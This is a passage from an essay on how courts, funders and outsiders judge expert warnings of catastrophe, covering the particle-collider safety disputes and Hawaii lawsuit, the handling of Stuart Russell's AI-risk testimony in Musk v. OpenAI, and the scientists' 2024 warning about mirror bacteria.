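People who need a number before then have to choose one. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy asked whether the benefits of faster science outweigh the danger that it makes biological catastrophes more likely. He treated the tournament's forecasts as the best available, while warning that they might be wrong, and his results depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used. Karger advises trying a decision with both groups' numbers and being unsure of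 it if the answer changes. Sometimes the answer stays the same. One of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration thought that a 1 per cent chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance, since either risk would be far too high.

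## Courts asked to judge: particle colliders and Musk v. OpenAI

Judges are in much the same position as Goldman's novice, except that they can't put off deciding until the specialists agree. They rarely know the science, and they hear experts whom the two sides have hired. Unlike other outsiders, though, they can make people hand over documents and answer questions under oath.

Two American cases that touched on human extinction have come before courts with these powers. In 2008, opponents of a particle collider asked a court in Hawaii to stop it because they thought it might destroy the Earth. In 2024, Elon Musk, who had been warning about AI for a decade, sued OpenAI in California. When the case came to trial in 2026, he wanted an expert to tell the jury that AI could end in catastrophe.

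### The collider scares

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start RHIC, a collider that smashes heavy atomic nuclei together. Walter Wagner wrote to *Scientific American*, worried that it might make a black hole. The law professor Eric Johnson describes in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) how the attempt to reassure Wagner backfired. The physicist Frank Wilczek, who later won a Nobel Prize, replied in the magazine that the black hole scenario was not credible. But he added that strangelets, tiny lumps of a hypothetical substance called strange matter, were a "speculative but quite respectable possibility". In the worst case, a strangelet would convert everything it touched into more strange matter, until the Earth was a ball about a hundred metres across. Wilczek thought this was implausible too, but journalists began asking whether RHIC was safe.

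The laboratory's director asked Wilczek and three other physicists for a safety review. Three theorists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, wrote a second one. CERN was planning a much more powerful machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which would also collide heavy nuclei.

Both laboratories have relied heavily on what physicists call the cosmic-ray argument:

1. Cosmic rays are particles that cross space at nearly the speed of light. They have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years.
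2. Some of these collisions release more energy than a collider can.
3. If such collisions could make something that destroys planets or stars, it would have destroyed a great many by now.
4. The planets and stars are still there, so the collider is safe.

In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Wilczek and his colleagues applied this to strangelets in two places, the surface of the Moon and the space between the stars, where debris from collisions drifts into the clouds that form new stars. Dangerous strangelets would have ended up inside those stars, and astronomers would presumably have noticed.

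### Why black holes required dead stars

The 1999 reviewers spent little time on black holes because no foreseeable collider would have had nearly enough energy to make one. Two years later, physicists calculated that if space has extra, hidden dimensions, the LHC might make a black hole every second. CERN's next safety study, in 2003, accepted this but relied on Stephen Hawking's theory that black holes give off radiation and shrink, so that very small ones would vanish almost at once.

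Nobody has observed this radiation. In 2004 William Unruh, whose work had helped establish the theory, wrote with a colleague that whether real black holes emit it "remains an open question". Wagner seized on the paper. Unruh told the New York Times that the critics had missed his point, and that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

The cosmic-ray argument had a gap if microscopic black holes did not evaporate. A cosmic ray hits an atom that is almost at rest, so whatever the collision produces keeps moving very fast. A black hole produced this way could fly straight through the Earth, because atoms are almost entirely empty space. In the LHC, two protons collide head-on and their momentum largely cancels, so a black hole could be slow enough to stay in the Earth. The Earth's survival is therefore good evidence only about fast black holes.

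Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Michelangelo Mangano of CERN spent months trying to close the gap. They first calculated how fast a stable black hole would grow inside the Earth. In a universe with seven or more dimensions, the growth would take billions of years, by which time the Sun will probably have swallowed the Earth. With five dimensions, however, it could take as little as 300,000 years, which they did not find reassuring enough.

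Giddings and Mangano then looked for objects dense enough to stop a fast black hole. Neutron stars are easily dense enough, at more than four billion tonnes per tablespoon, but their strong magnetic fields slow incoming cosmic rays so much that the collisions might be weaker than the LHC's. White dwarfs, the dense remains of ordinary stars, are less tightly packed, and many of them also have strong fields. They found eight with a suitable mass, a weak enough field and a great enough age. If cosmic rays made black holes that could threaten the Earth, these eight stars would have been destroyed long ago.

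Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". A group of CERN physicists then used their work in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), which says that such black holes "present no conceivable danger". The committee that checked the review wrote that it excluded "any possibility" of danger. As Johnson points out, the description of the risk went from insignificant to inconceivable to impossible as the papers moved up through CERN, although nobody had added any evidence. A judge who knew no physics could have discovered this by comparing the three conclusions.

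### The critics and the reviewers

The reviewers had much stronger credentials than the critics. Four physicists at leading American universities wrote the Brookhaven review, and all five members of CERN's 2008 group came from its theory division. Wagner's fellow plaintiff in Hawaii, Luis Sancho, described himself as a leading researcher in "Time Theory".

Other critics had scientific careers, but not in particle physics. Otto Rössler of the University of Tübingen had trained in immunology, become a pioneer of chaos theory and published more than 300 papers. His shortest estimate was that the LHC might destroy the Earth slightly more than five years after its first collisions at full energy. He admitted that the warning came from "a group almost devoid of credentials in the field". Two journals rejected his paper, and a director at one of Germany's Max Planck Institutes called the argument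 invalid and inconsistent. The LHC came close to its full energy in 2015, so at least his shortest estimate has proved wrong.

Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist who had become a German civil servant, was harder to dismiss. He called Giddings and Mangano's paper excellent and argued only that it left some risk. His first argument was that black holes might grow quickly under one alternative theory. His second was that they might be smaller than the paper assumed, in which case they could pass through a white dwarf without stopping. Giddings and Mangano replied to the first argument within 19 days, accusing Plaga of applying a formula inconsistently, but did not mention the second. Johnson, writing a year later, had found no answer to it from CERN.

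A listener who compared credentials would have sided with the physicists and, as far as anyone can tell, would have been right. But even well-credentialed physicists made mistakes in the safety reviews. In 1999 the CERN theorists wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, pointed out that their calculation showed only that disaster was unlikely early in such a run. If a machine has a 1 in 500 million chance of destroying the Earth each year, the risk is 1 in 50 million over ten years but about 63 per cent over 500 million years.

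Kent also found a problem in the Brookhaven review. Under one set of assumptions the four physicists could show only that the risk was below 1 in 5,000, which they said left "a comfortable margin of error". After he wrote to them, they recalculated the limit as 1 in 50,000, thanked him, and withdrew their opinion on how much risk was acceptable. Even at the new limit, the expected number of deaths in a population of six billion would have been 120,000. (The limit was a ceiling and not an estimate, and the physicists thought the true risk was far lower.)

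Finding these errors depended more on understanding probability than on knowing about strange matter. Specialists who are right about particles can still reason badly about risk, and a careful outsider may notice when they do.

### The lawsuit in Hawaii

Wagner and Sancho sued the US Department of Energy in 2008 without a lawyer. They could not easily sue CERN, which has immunity from legal process in Switzerland and France, where the LHC is located. A Swiss court dismissed another suit because of that immunity, and the European Court of Human Rights turned down a request for an emergency order in a short email that gave no reasons. Wagner and Sancho relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law that requires the government to study the environmental effects of its major actions. The United States had helped pay for the LHC and was taking part in its research.

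Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, because the American contribution was too small a part of the project to bring it under the Act. She therefore never decided whether the LHC was dangerous or which experts to listen to. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but thought that elected politicians should settle it. Even if Wagner and Sancho had won, the LHC would have been delayed only until the government finished an environmental report.

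Johnson thinks a court could stop an experiment just because it might be dangerous, and his best precedent is a dispute about a coal mine in Kentucky in the 1940s. A railway company feared that the mining would bring a hillside down on its trains. Equal numbers of experts testified on each side about whether the danger was real. The trial judge let the mining continue, partly because a landslide would have to coincide with a passing train to kill anyone. In 1946 an appeal court reversed this, declaring that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". The appeal judges did not need to decide which experts were right, because they thought that even a small chance of killing passengers was enough to stop the mining.

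That reasoning is hard to apply to every alarming claim. Under one common test, a court will halt an activity until trial if the plaintiff raises "serious questions" and stands to lose far more from a wrong decision than the defendant does. A plaintiff who alleges that the activity could end the world easily meets the second condition. The case then depends on whether the questions are serious, and a judge may have as little as ten days before the hearing to find out.

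### What Rule 702 and Daubert screen for

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows a witness to give expert opinions in American federal courts only if the witness is qualified and the opinions are relevant and reliable. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) the Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for checking this. It suggested they consider whether anyone has tested the theory or could test it, whether other scientists have reviewed it and the expert has published it, how often the method gives wrong answers, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it. Courts had previously relied on general acceptance alone.

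A judge applying the Daubert standard assesses how an expert reached a conclusion and does not have to agree with it. If the method is sound enough, the jury hears the evidence and decides how much to believe. The standard is good for excluding people who have no method, but much less useful for choosing between two qualified experts who both have one.

Johnson went through the Daubert factors for the LHC and found that each failed. A test that confirmed Rössler's theory would also destroy the court, and a year of running safely would not prove CERN right, because some of the feared black holes would grow unnoticed for centuries. Journals had not published the critics' papers, but physicists had scrutinised them online. General acceptance strongly favoured CERN, but the plaintiffs' complaint was that the physicists who accepted the safety argument had misjudged the risk of their own experiment.

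### When every expert has a stake

Johnson worried most that almost everyone competent to testify had a personal interest in the result. Nearly 9,000 physicists were officially working on CERN's experiments, and the laboratory boasted that half the world's particle physicists came there for their research. In 1993 the US Congress had cancelled an even larger collider in Texas after spending $2 billion, and universities then hired fewer particle physicists. Physicists concluded that they should stick together. Giddings had no post at CERN while he worked on the black-hole paper, but CERN had already approved him for a visiting position, which he took up later. The critics also had a personal interest, because they thought the collider might kill them.

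This is a serious problem, but Johnson probably overstates it. A disaster would have killed CERN's physicists and their children too, and nobody would knowingly accept a real chance of destroying the planet to keep a job. Self-interest could have misled them only by making them too ready to believe the machine was safe. Francesco Calogero, a theoretical physicist who looked into the RHIC dispute, suspected something similar. He thought many of his colleagues cared more about how their statements would affect the public than about complete objectivity.

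Some experts also had the opposite incentive. Physicists in other fields had spoken out against the Texas collider because they hoped to get its funding. Such physicists would have gained a lot by finding a fatal flaw in the LHC's safety case, but none seems to have produced one.

Since a judge could not check the physics, Johnson proposed examining how the physicists had gone about their work. He suggested four things that a court could investigate:

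- **Whether the underlying theory might be wrong.** A court can find out how new it is and how often physicists have recently changed their minds about it.
- **Whether the scientists might have made mistakes.** A court can count the assumptions and see how much depends on a few observations. For five of the eight white dwarfs, Giddings and Mangano cited only a single paper.
- **Whether the organisation discourages doubt.** Investigators of the 2003 Columbia disaster blamed NASA's culture as much as the piece of foam that damaged the space shuttle.
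- **Whether anyone's interests have influenced the result.** A court can demand emails, and lawyers can question the scientists about careers and funding.

On the first point, CERN's record looks poor:

| Year | Why black holes were not a danger | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | No foreseeable collider could make one | Physicists showed in 2001 that the LHC might |
| 2003 | They would evaporate at once | Unruh called the evaporation an open question in 2004 |
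| 2008 | They would grow too slowly, or would already have eaten eight white dwarfs | Plaga raised objections, and CERN answered some of them |

Johnson sees a series of retreats, each to an argument that CERN presented with the same total confidence. The table also allows a kinder reading. Giddings and Mangano replaced an argument that depended on untested theory with one that depended mostly on observable stars, as good safety work should. CERN still expected evaporation, and had added a second argument in case it didn't happen. But outsiders should be worried that CERN never seemed to consider any answer except "safe". A lawyer could usefully have asked its physicists what finding would have made them delay the machine.

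Johnson's four tests are useful for judging how far to trust an assurance, but much less useful for judging how likely a disaster is. Every large scientific project has careers, budgets and loyal staff behind it, so a court that treated these as "serious questions" on their own could stop nearly any such project. Johnson recognised this, and he took no position on whether a judge should have stopped the LHC.

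### Allowing for a flawed argument

The philosopher Toby Ord and two colleagues offered a way of putting numbers on this kind of doubt. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable*, the result is really the probability of disaster if the expert's argument is sound. The argument might instead contain a mistaken theory, a bad model or a slip in the arithmetic. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the safety argument is sound. The overall probability is then:

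P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

P(X|A) is the risk if the argument is sound, which is the number the expert reports. P(X|not A) is the risk if it isn't. Suppose that physicists put the risk at one in a billion, that their argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the risk would be one in ten thousand if it were. The first term of the sum is 0.999 × 10⁻⁹, or just under one in a billion, and the second is 0.001 × 10⁻⁴, or one in ten million. The total is about one in ten million, roughly a hundred times the physicists' figure, and about 99 per cent of it comes from the possibility that their argument is flawed.

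Making the physicists' number smaller hardly changes the total. CERN's physicists never published odds for a black-hole disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned odds of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford. If we use that figure in the example instead of one in a billion, the total is still one in ten million.

Scientific arguments fail fairly often. Johnson reports several of the figures that Ord and colleagues collected. Journals retract at least 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large medical database, and many flawed papers are presumably never retracted. A check of two leading journals found errors in about 11 per cent of statistical results. The most dramatic example from Ord and colleagues is an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The bomb's designers expected a yield of five megatons, but they had overlooked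 a reaction in one of the forms of lithium in the fuel, and the yield was fifteen. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat outside the danger zone, and one of its crew died.

A critic can object that somebody made up the last figure in the example. No one has any data on how often the Earth ends when a physicist's safety argument turns out to be flawed. Most mistakes are also harmless, since the conclusion of a flawed paper may still be true. And the made-up figure largely decides the answer:

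| Assumed risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Johnson found a similar weakness in a calculation by Richard Posner, a federal judge who had written a book about catastrophes. Posner assumed that RHIC had a 1 in 10 million chance each year of ending the world, priced human extinction at $600 trillion, and guessed that the research was worth $250 million a year. He concluded that RHIC's costs would exceed its benefits by $100 million. Johnson raised the value of the research to $350 million a year and lowered the price of a life from $50,000 to $35,000. With those changes, the benefits exceeded the costs by $1.1 billion.

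The best reply is that nobody can avoid using a made-up number. Someone who reports only the physicists' one in a billion implicitly assumes, also without data, that the risk is negligible if the physicists are wrong. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the Challenger disaster, argues that people who manage risks must constantly use rough and disputed probabilities from experts. Because doing nothing is also a choice, they can't avoid this by refusing to decide.

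This reply justifies using a rough figure, but it doesn't justify trusting the result to within a factor of a hundred. The formula is most useful for showing what would reduce the risk. In the example, calculating the one in a billion more precisely wouldn't help, but a second safety argument could help a lot. Suppose the second argument also has a 999 in 1,000 chance of being sound, the two fail independently, and either one alone would keep the risk at one in a billion. Both would then be flawed only one time in a million, and the overall risk would fall from about one in ten million to about 1.1 in a billion.

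The argument from the survival of white dwarfs is useful mainly because it could hold even if the argument that black holes evaporate is wrong. But the same small community had produced and checked both arguments, so they could share a mistake. A review by physicists with no connection to CERN would have been worth more than one by another CERN committee.

### Stuart Russell in Oakland

Musk's case was mainly about money and promises. He had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, when it was a nonprofit, and accused Sam Altman and other leaders of turning it into a business without his knowledge. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury would hear two claims, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, and that its verdict would only advise the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers.

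Musk hired Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist and textbook author, to explain what was at stake in AI. OpenAI tried to keep him out. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*, OpenAI's lawyers called his views "dystopian", "speculative" and "alarmist", although Altman himself had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

Local News Matters reported that at a hearing on 13 March 2026, OpenAI's lawyers attacked Russell's evidence but did not dispute his academic credentials. They said that he had put the risk to humanity at 1 to 3 per cent a year over ten years, or about 10 to 26 per cent in total, without a scientific basis. They also feared that jurors would start worrying about their own families. Musk's lawyers answered that Russell had only cited industry leaders' estimates to support his view that there was a risk.

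The judge ruled twelve days later, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). Russell had offered four opinions:

| Russell's opinion | Ruling |
|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | Allowed |
| Without more investment and progress in understanding and controlling AI, it poses substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and wider harm | Allowed |
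| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) despite the risks | Allowed |
| If people do not deal with the risks adequately, they could become catastrophic | Excluded |

The judge excluded the fourth opinion partly because Russell had cited other people's estimates of the probability of extinction, which Musk's side confirmed he did not adopt as his own. An expert may not simply pass on hearsay, the legal term for what others have said outside court. She also applied Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude evidence if the danger of unfairly prejudicing the jury greatly outweighs its value. These reasons were narrower than OpenAI's objection that the opinion was speculative and unreliable. She found Russell qualified to discuss AI's risks, noting that he had studied the subject for nearly fifty years, and in this order she treated the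 dangers of AI as directly relevant to Musk's theory of the case.

In the same order, the judge allowed an estimate by Musk's damages expert that 50 to 75 per cent of OpenAI's value was due to Musk's contributions. OpenAI objected that he had followed no accepted method. The judge replied that he had set out the factors he used and how they led to his estimate, so the jury could decide how much to believe. Russell's numbers were uncertain too, but he had borrowed them, so he could not defend them under questioning the way the damages expert could defend his own estimate.

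This seems right about the numbers, because repeating someone else's probability adds no independent testimony, however eminent the person repeating it. It is less clear why the whole opinion had to be excluded. Russell could have explained how a capable system might escape control without giving any probability, and his half-century in the field would have supported that explanation as well as it supported his other three opinions.

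On 30 April, before the jury came in, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo tried again to bring up extinction. "We all could die because of AI," he told the judge. In March she had kept extinction out because Russell's numbers were borrowed, but this time she objected to the subject itself. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) quotes her as saying, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She accepted that there were risks but refused to let them sidetrack a dispute about a charity.

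Russell testified on 4 May. *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he was charging $5,000 an hour. He told the jury about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and users whose attachment to chatbots had led them into psychosis. He also warned that whichever company reached AGI first would pull further and further ahead. The Daubert test doesn't exclude experts for taking a fee, and jurors decide whether the fee affects an expert's evidence. Russell's fee probably made little difference to what he said, because he had been saying similar things in public since at least 2014.

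Jurors did hear about extinction from Musk. He testified that he had wanted a counterweight to Google because AI might cure every disease or "could also kill everyone". Because he was explaining why he had helped to found OpenAI, he did not need to be an expert or show that the fear was reasonable. The rules of evidence thus let Musk, who had a rival AI company, xAI, tell the jury that everyone might die, while the professor who had studied the subject for nearly fifty years had to leave it out. The judge had, however, ruled that xAI was "highly relevant" to Musk's credibility and financial incentives.

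None of this decided the case. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* observed that Russell, the only expert Musk called on AI itself, could not show that OpenAI had broken a particular promise. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the nine jurors deliberated for two hours on 18 May and found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted their verdict the same day. Musk told his followers that she had used the jury as a "fig leaf", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and said he would appeal.

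Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers in April that a federal court might one day hold a trial about whether AI had damaged humanity. If it does, an expert who wants to give the jury a probability of extinction will have to adopt the number as their own and explain where it came from. Russell's side was not willing to do that in Oakland, even though Russell is one of the best-qualified witnesses in the world.

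## Mirror bacteria: a funder brings specialists together

People who feared that mirror bacteria could cause a catastrophe looked for experts who could prove them wrong. Open Philanthropy paid for much of the search, which ended with 38 scientists signing a public warning.

Mirror bacteria are hypothetical bacteria whose molecules would all be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Every known organism uses right-handed DNA and builds its proteins from left-handed parts, and a mirror bacterium would do the reverse.

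Handedness matters because living things recognise each other largely by the shapes of their molecules. Immune sensors fit parts of common invaders, but they might fit the mirror images of those parts as badly as a right glove fits a left hand. The viruses that kill bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many creatures that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. In the worst case, mirror bacteria would spread through soil and water and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. Scientists might be able to create mirror life in ten to 30 years, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026).

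### Two conversations that began in 2019

Synthetic biologists redesign living things or try to build them from scratch. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Northern Virginia to suggest bold ideas for the US National Science Foundation to fund. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reports that they chose mirror bacteria. They hoped to learn about the origin of life and find new ways to make drugs. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who was there, recalls that everybody thought the idea was cool.

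The foundation then funded a team that included the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala. Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism* puts the grants at about $4 million, while Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* gives $3 million. Nobody at the meeting was an immunologist or a specialist in infectious disease. Chemists at Purdue University had briefly warned in 1992 that natural enemies could not attack an escaped mirror organism, but nobody had followed up.

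Open Philanthropy's staff had been compiling files on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who studies the dangers of biotechnology, was also becoming suspicious of mirror life. Zimmer (2024) wrote in the New York Times that Esvelt took his concerns to the foundation's biosecurity experts, who then brought the other scientists together. In Ornes's account, someone at the foundation had suggested the subject to Esvelt, and in 2019 the foundation began paying for his biosecurity research, including work on mirror life. Both accounts could be true, since Esvelt may have wondered about mirror life, received money to study it, and then returned to the foundation with his concerns. But if the idea came from the foundation, its staff could not treat his suspicion as independent of their own.

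Esvelt was not an expert in most of the fields involved. At a restaurant in February 2022, he explained his fears to David Relman, an infectious disease specialist at Stanford, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman couldn't find one, so he asked ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists he knew. None of them could reassure him, and each found something new in the argument. Grundmann advises laypeople to go with the great majority of specialists, but there was no majority view to follow because hardly any specialist had considered the question.

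In early 2024 Relman visited Glass with James Wagstaff, a structural biologist from Open Philanthropy. Glass first thought the danger couldn't be real, then began to feel ill as they went through the arguments. He and Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate in Chicago, later chaired a working group. James Smith, who helped coordinate it, told 80,000 Hours that its members argued over the exact wording in a single shared document.

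They published their warning in *Science* in December 2024, along with a 299-page technical report. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also asked funders not to fund such work. The 38 authors included 16 members of national academies and two Nobel laureates.

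### What each field supplied

A mirror bacterium could cause a global catastrophe only if several things were true at once, and each is a question for different specialists.

| Specialists | Their question | What they contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Chemists and synthetic biologists | Could anyone make one? | Each group had missed how much progress the other had made |
| Immunologists | Would the body fight it? | The body might fail to detect it, and so never mount a proper defence |
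| Plant scientists | Would plants resist it? | Plants also rely on sensors that might miss it, though scientists know less about them |
| Ecologists and evolutionary biologists | Would it survive outdoors? | It might grow slowly, but it would have few enemies and would keep evolving |
| Biosecurity experts | Could people contain it? | Laboratories have accidents, and somebody might release it deliberately |

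Any of these specialists could have ended the worry by showing that the answer to their own question was reassuring, and some at first thought they could. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, knew that the body can make antibodies against almost any shape, and asked, "Who cares if it's a mirror?" He changed his mind after looking at the earlier steps, in which the immune system must detect an invader before it makes antibodies in quantity. A survey of immunologists in 2023 might well have found many who shared his first view.

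The plant biologist Jonathan Jones told Zimmer that the discussion felt at first like science fiction. Most of the 38 say they were sceptical at first. Their change of mind is better evidence than agreement from people who were worried from the start, but it shouldn't count as 38 separate verdicts on the whole argument, because an ecologist can't check the immunology and has to trust the immunologists. The accepted manuscript, *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, names only 19 of the 38 as contributors to the technical report. An outsider might do better to treat the warning as five judgments, each from a few people who know one subject well.

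The group was also testing whether it could rule out a disaster, which is different from showing that one is likely. Vaughn Cooper, an evolutionary biologist, said that they had all done their best to refute the idea and had failed. The group thought mirror bacteria would probably evade many immune defences, but said only that it could not rule out the worst case. It gave no probability in *Science*, so readers who want to compare the danger with forecasts for AI or nuclear war would have to estimate one themselves.

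### Kate Adamala and testimony against interest

Adamala had more to lose than most of the signers because she had been paid to work towards making a mirror cell, which would have created what she called "a second tree of life". She gave the project up, and in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, she wrote that she had not been equipped to consider how it might affect human health or the environment.

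This is testimony against interest, a statement that harms the interests of the person who makes it. American courts usually exclude hearsay, but they make an exception for similar statements. If the speaker cannot testify, a court may admit an earlier statement so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

The likelihood ratio, used earlier for signatures on open letters, shows why such testimony counts for more. The numbers here are invented.

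| Who gives the warning | Chance they would warn if the danger is serious | Chance they would warn if it is not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with no stake | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Someone whose own project would end | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| Someone whose job is to look for dangers | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |

A researcher with a project to protect is less likely to give a warning, whether or not the danger is real. Their warning is stronger evidence because that stake prevents a larger share of false alarms (three-quarters in the table) than of true ones (a third). People rarely abandon a project they love unless the argument against it is strong. If the stake halved both chances of a warning, to 30 and 10 per cent, the ratio would still be 3 and the sacrifice would not make the warning stronger evidence.

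Adamala's decision is therefore good evidence that the argument persuaded someone who had reason to resist it. It is weaker evidence about immune systems and oceans, because she is not an expert on either and says other people's evidence convinced her. On her own subject, she thinks scientists could eventually make a mirror cell, but believing this was never against her interest, since researchers like to think their goals are achievable.

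Her sacrifice may also have been smaller than it looks. The grants were five years old, a mirror cell was still far off, and she already worked on biosafety, where the warning probably didn't hurt her reputation. Even so, she told Ornes that she was embarrassed not to have been the first to raise the risks, and few scientists would volunteer that they had overlooked a possible global catastrophe in their own project.

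Glass felt that much of his work over the last 20 years could have been preparing the way for a disaster. However, the group recommended that much research on ordinary synthetic cells, his specialty, should continue. The proposed limits would restrict his work less than that of some scientists who did not sign.

### The critics

In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, says a mirror bacterium would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" because it could not use much of the food that natural organisms eat and would face fierce competition from them. He ranks the danger about 382nd on his list of threats to humanity. Adamala replies that a mirror bacterium would not have to be the fittest organism. She compares it to the tortoise that beat the hare, because it could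 keep multiplying slowly if nothing killed it. Ellington thinks she and her colleagues have not examined the food problem seriously enough.

The most detailed criticism comes from Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror-image molecules. Zhu (2025) argued in *Nature* that mirror organisms are well beyond present science. His group needed nearly four years to make a single fragment of a mirror protein, and nobody can yet assemble even an ordinary living cell from its parts. Like Brooks's experience with robots, Zhu's experience helps in estimating how long the work will take, but is little help in predicting what would happen if somebody succeeded.

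Zhu also repeats an objection by R. Derda and colleagues about what would happen. Glycans, the complex sugars on the surface of cells, are less uniform in their handedness than proteins or DNA, so the immune system might react more strongly to a whole mirror bacterium than experiments with isolated mirror proteins suggest. Smith generally replies to such hopes that people with a defect in just one important part of the immune system can die of ordinary infections, so one working part may not be enough. He may be right, but Derda's objection, which came from scientists who were not among the 38, is a reminder that a panel can miss something.

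Zhu is closer to the group on policy than he sounds. He thinks a ban on creating dangerous organisms should be uncontroversial, but he objects to restricting basic research now over a distant possibility. He would wait until someone builds an ordinary self-replicating cell from parts, which he thinks would still leave time to regulate. Smith prefers to stop earlier, because people cannot unlearn a dangerous technique and can lift a pause if the danger turns out not to be real.

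They disagree most about the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. Adamala would forbid making a mirror version. Zhu has been trying to make one since 2016 because he thinks it would speed up the discovery of new drugs, so his opposition to the limits suits his own research. By the standard that favours Adamala's testimony, his should count for somewhat less than the same opinion from someone with no such project. But his project doesn't affect whether his arguments about glycans and drugs are sound.

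The signers evidently don't agree on everything, and some have doubts about a ban too. Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs signed the warning, then joined three other scholars in proposing that researchers stop and review their work at a series of decision points. Issues in Science and Technology's *How to Safely Study "Mirror Life"* (2025) describes this as a middle way between permission and prohibition. Another signer, the geneticist George Church, thinks mirror life might be possible within a couple of years, according to Smith, while most synthetic biologists say ten to 30.

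Alexander Titus, a member of a US government commission on biotechnology, told Zadeh that mirror life is a "doomsday scenario" that draws attention away from biological threats people can already measure. He also said that biosecurity experts risk becoming the boy who cried wolf. He could be right even if mirror bacteria would be as deadly as the group fears.

### Opinion since the warning

In February 2025, scientists marked the 50th anniversary of a conference at Asilomar, California, where geneticists had agreed to limit their own early experiments. Some of them wrote a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. By April, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed it. Scientists met to discuss mirror life in Paris, then in Manchester in September, days before a workshop at the US National Academies.

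Official bodies have mostly supported the warning. A German biosafety committee endorsed the analysis of the risks, and British government scientists concluded that countries should prevent the creation of mirror life. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers asked researchers to define red lines. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has said it will not fund research leading to a mirror microbe.

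Few of these statements are binding. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that Britain's main public research funder simply added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, was disappointed that no immediate moratorium followed the warning.

The official reviews are also less independent than one might assume from their number. The group had briefed the British government and the United Nations before publishing, and later reviewers could start from its 299-page technical report. A committee that reads the report and finds no serious mistake adds some evidence that it is right, but less than a committee that worked through the question from the beginning.

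Researchers can test parts of the argument without making anything dangerous. If a mirror-image drug fails against ordinary bacteria, the ordinary drug should fail against mirror bacteria in the same way. *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections* reports that mirror versions of several approved antibiotics mostly failed this test. More encouragingly, mice produced strong antibodies against short pieces of mirror protein when the researchers attached the pieces to something the immune system recognises and added an ingredient to boost the response. Reviewers found the main observations solid but thought the researchers had concluded too much from them.

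By 2026 scientists widely agreed about what to do, but much less about how large the danger was. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes Glass as saying that pretty much everyone agrees with the sentiment in the title. Glass helped lead the campaign, so his assessment is not independent. But Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity expert at King's College London who had no part in the project, agreed that nobody should make mirror organisms, and Zhu accepts a ban on dangerous ones. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, go further, describing an "emerging scientific consensus about the risks". Relman helped raise the alarm, and Ellington and Zhu would be unlikely to describe opinion about the risks that way.

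### Who chose the question?

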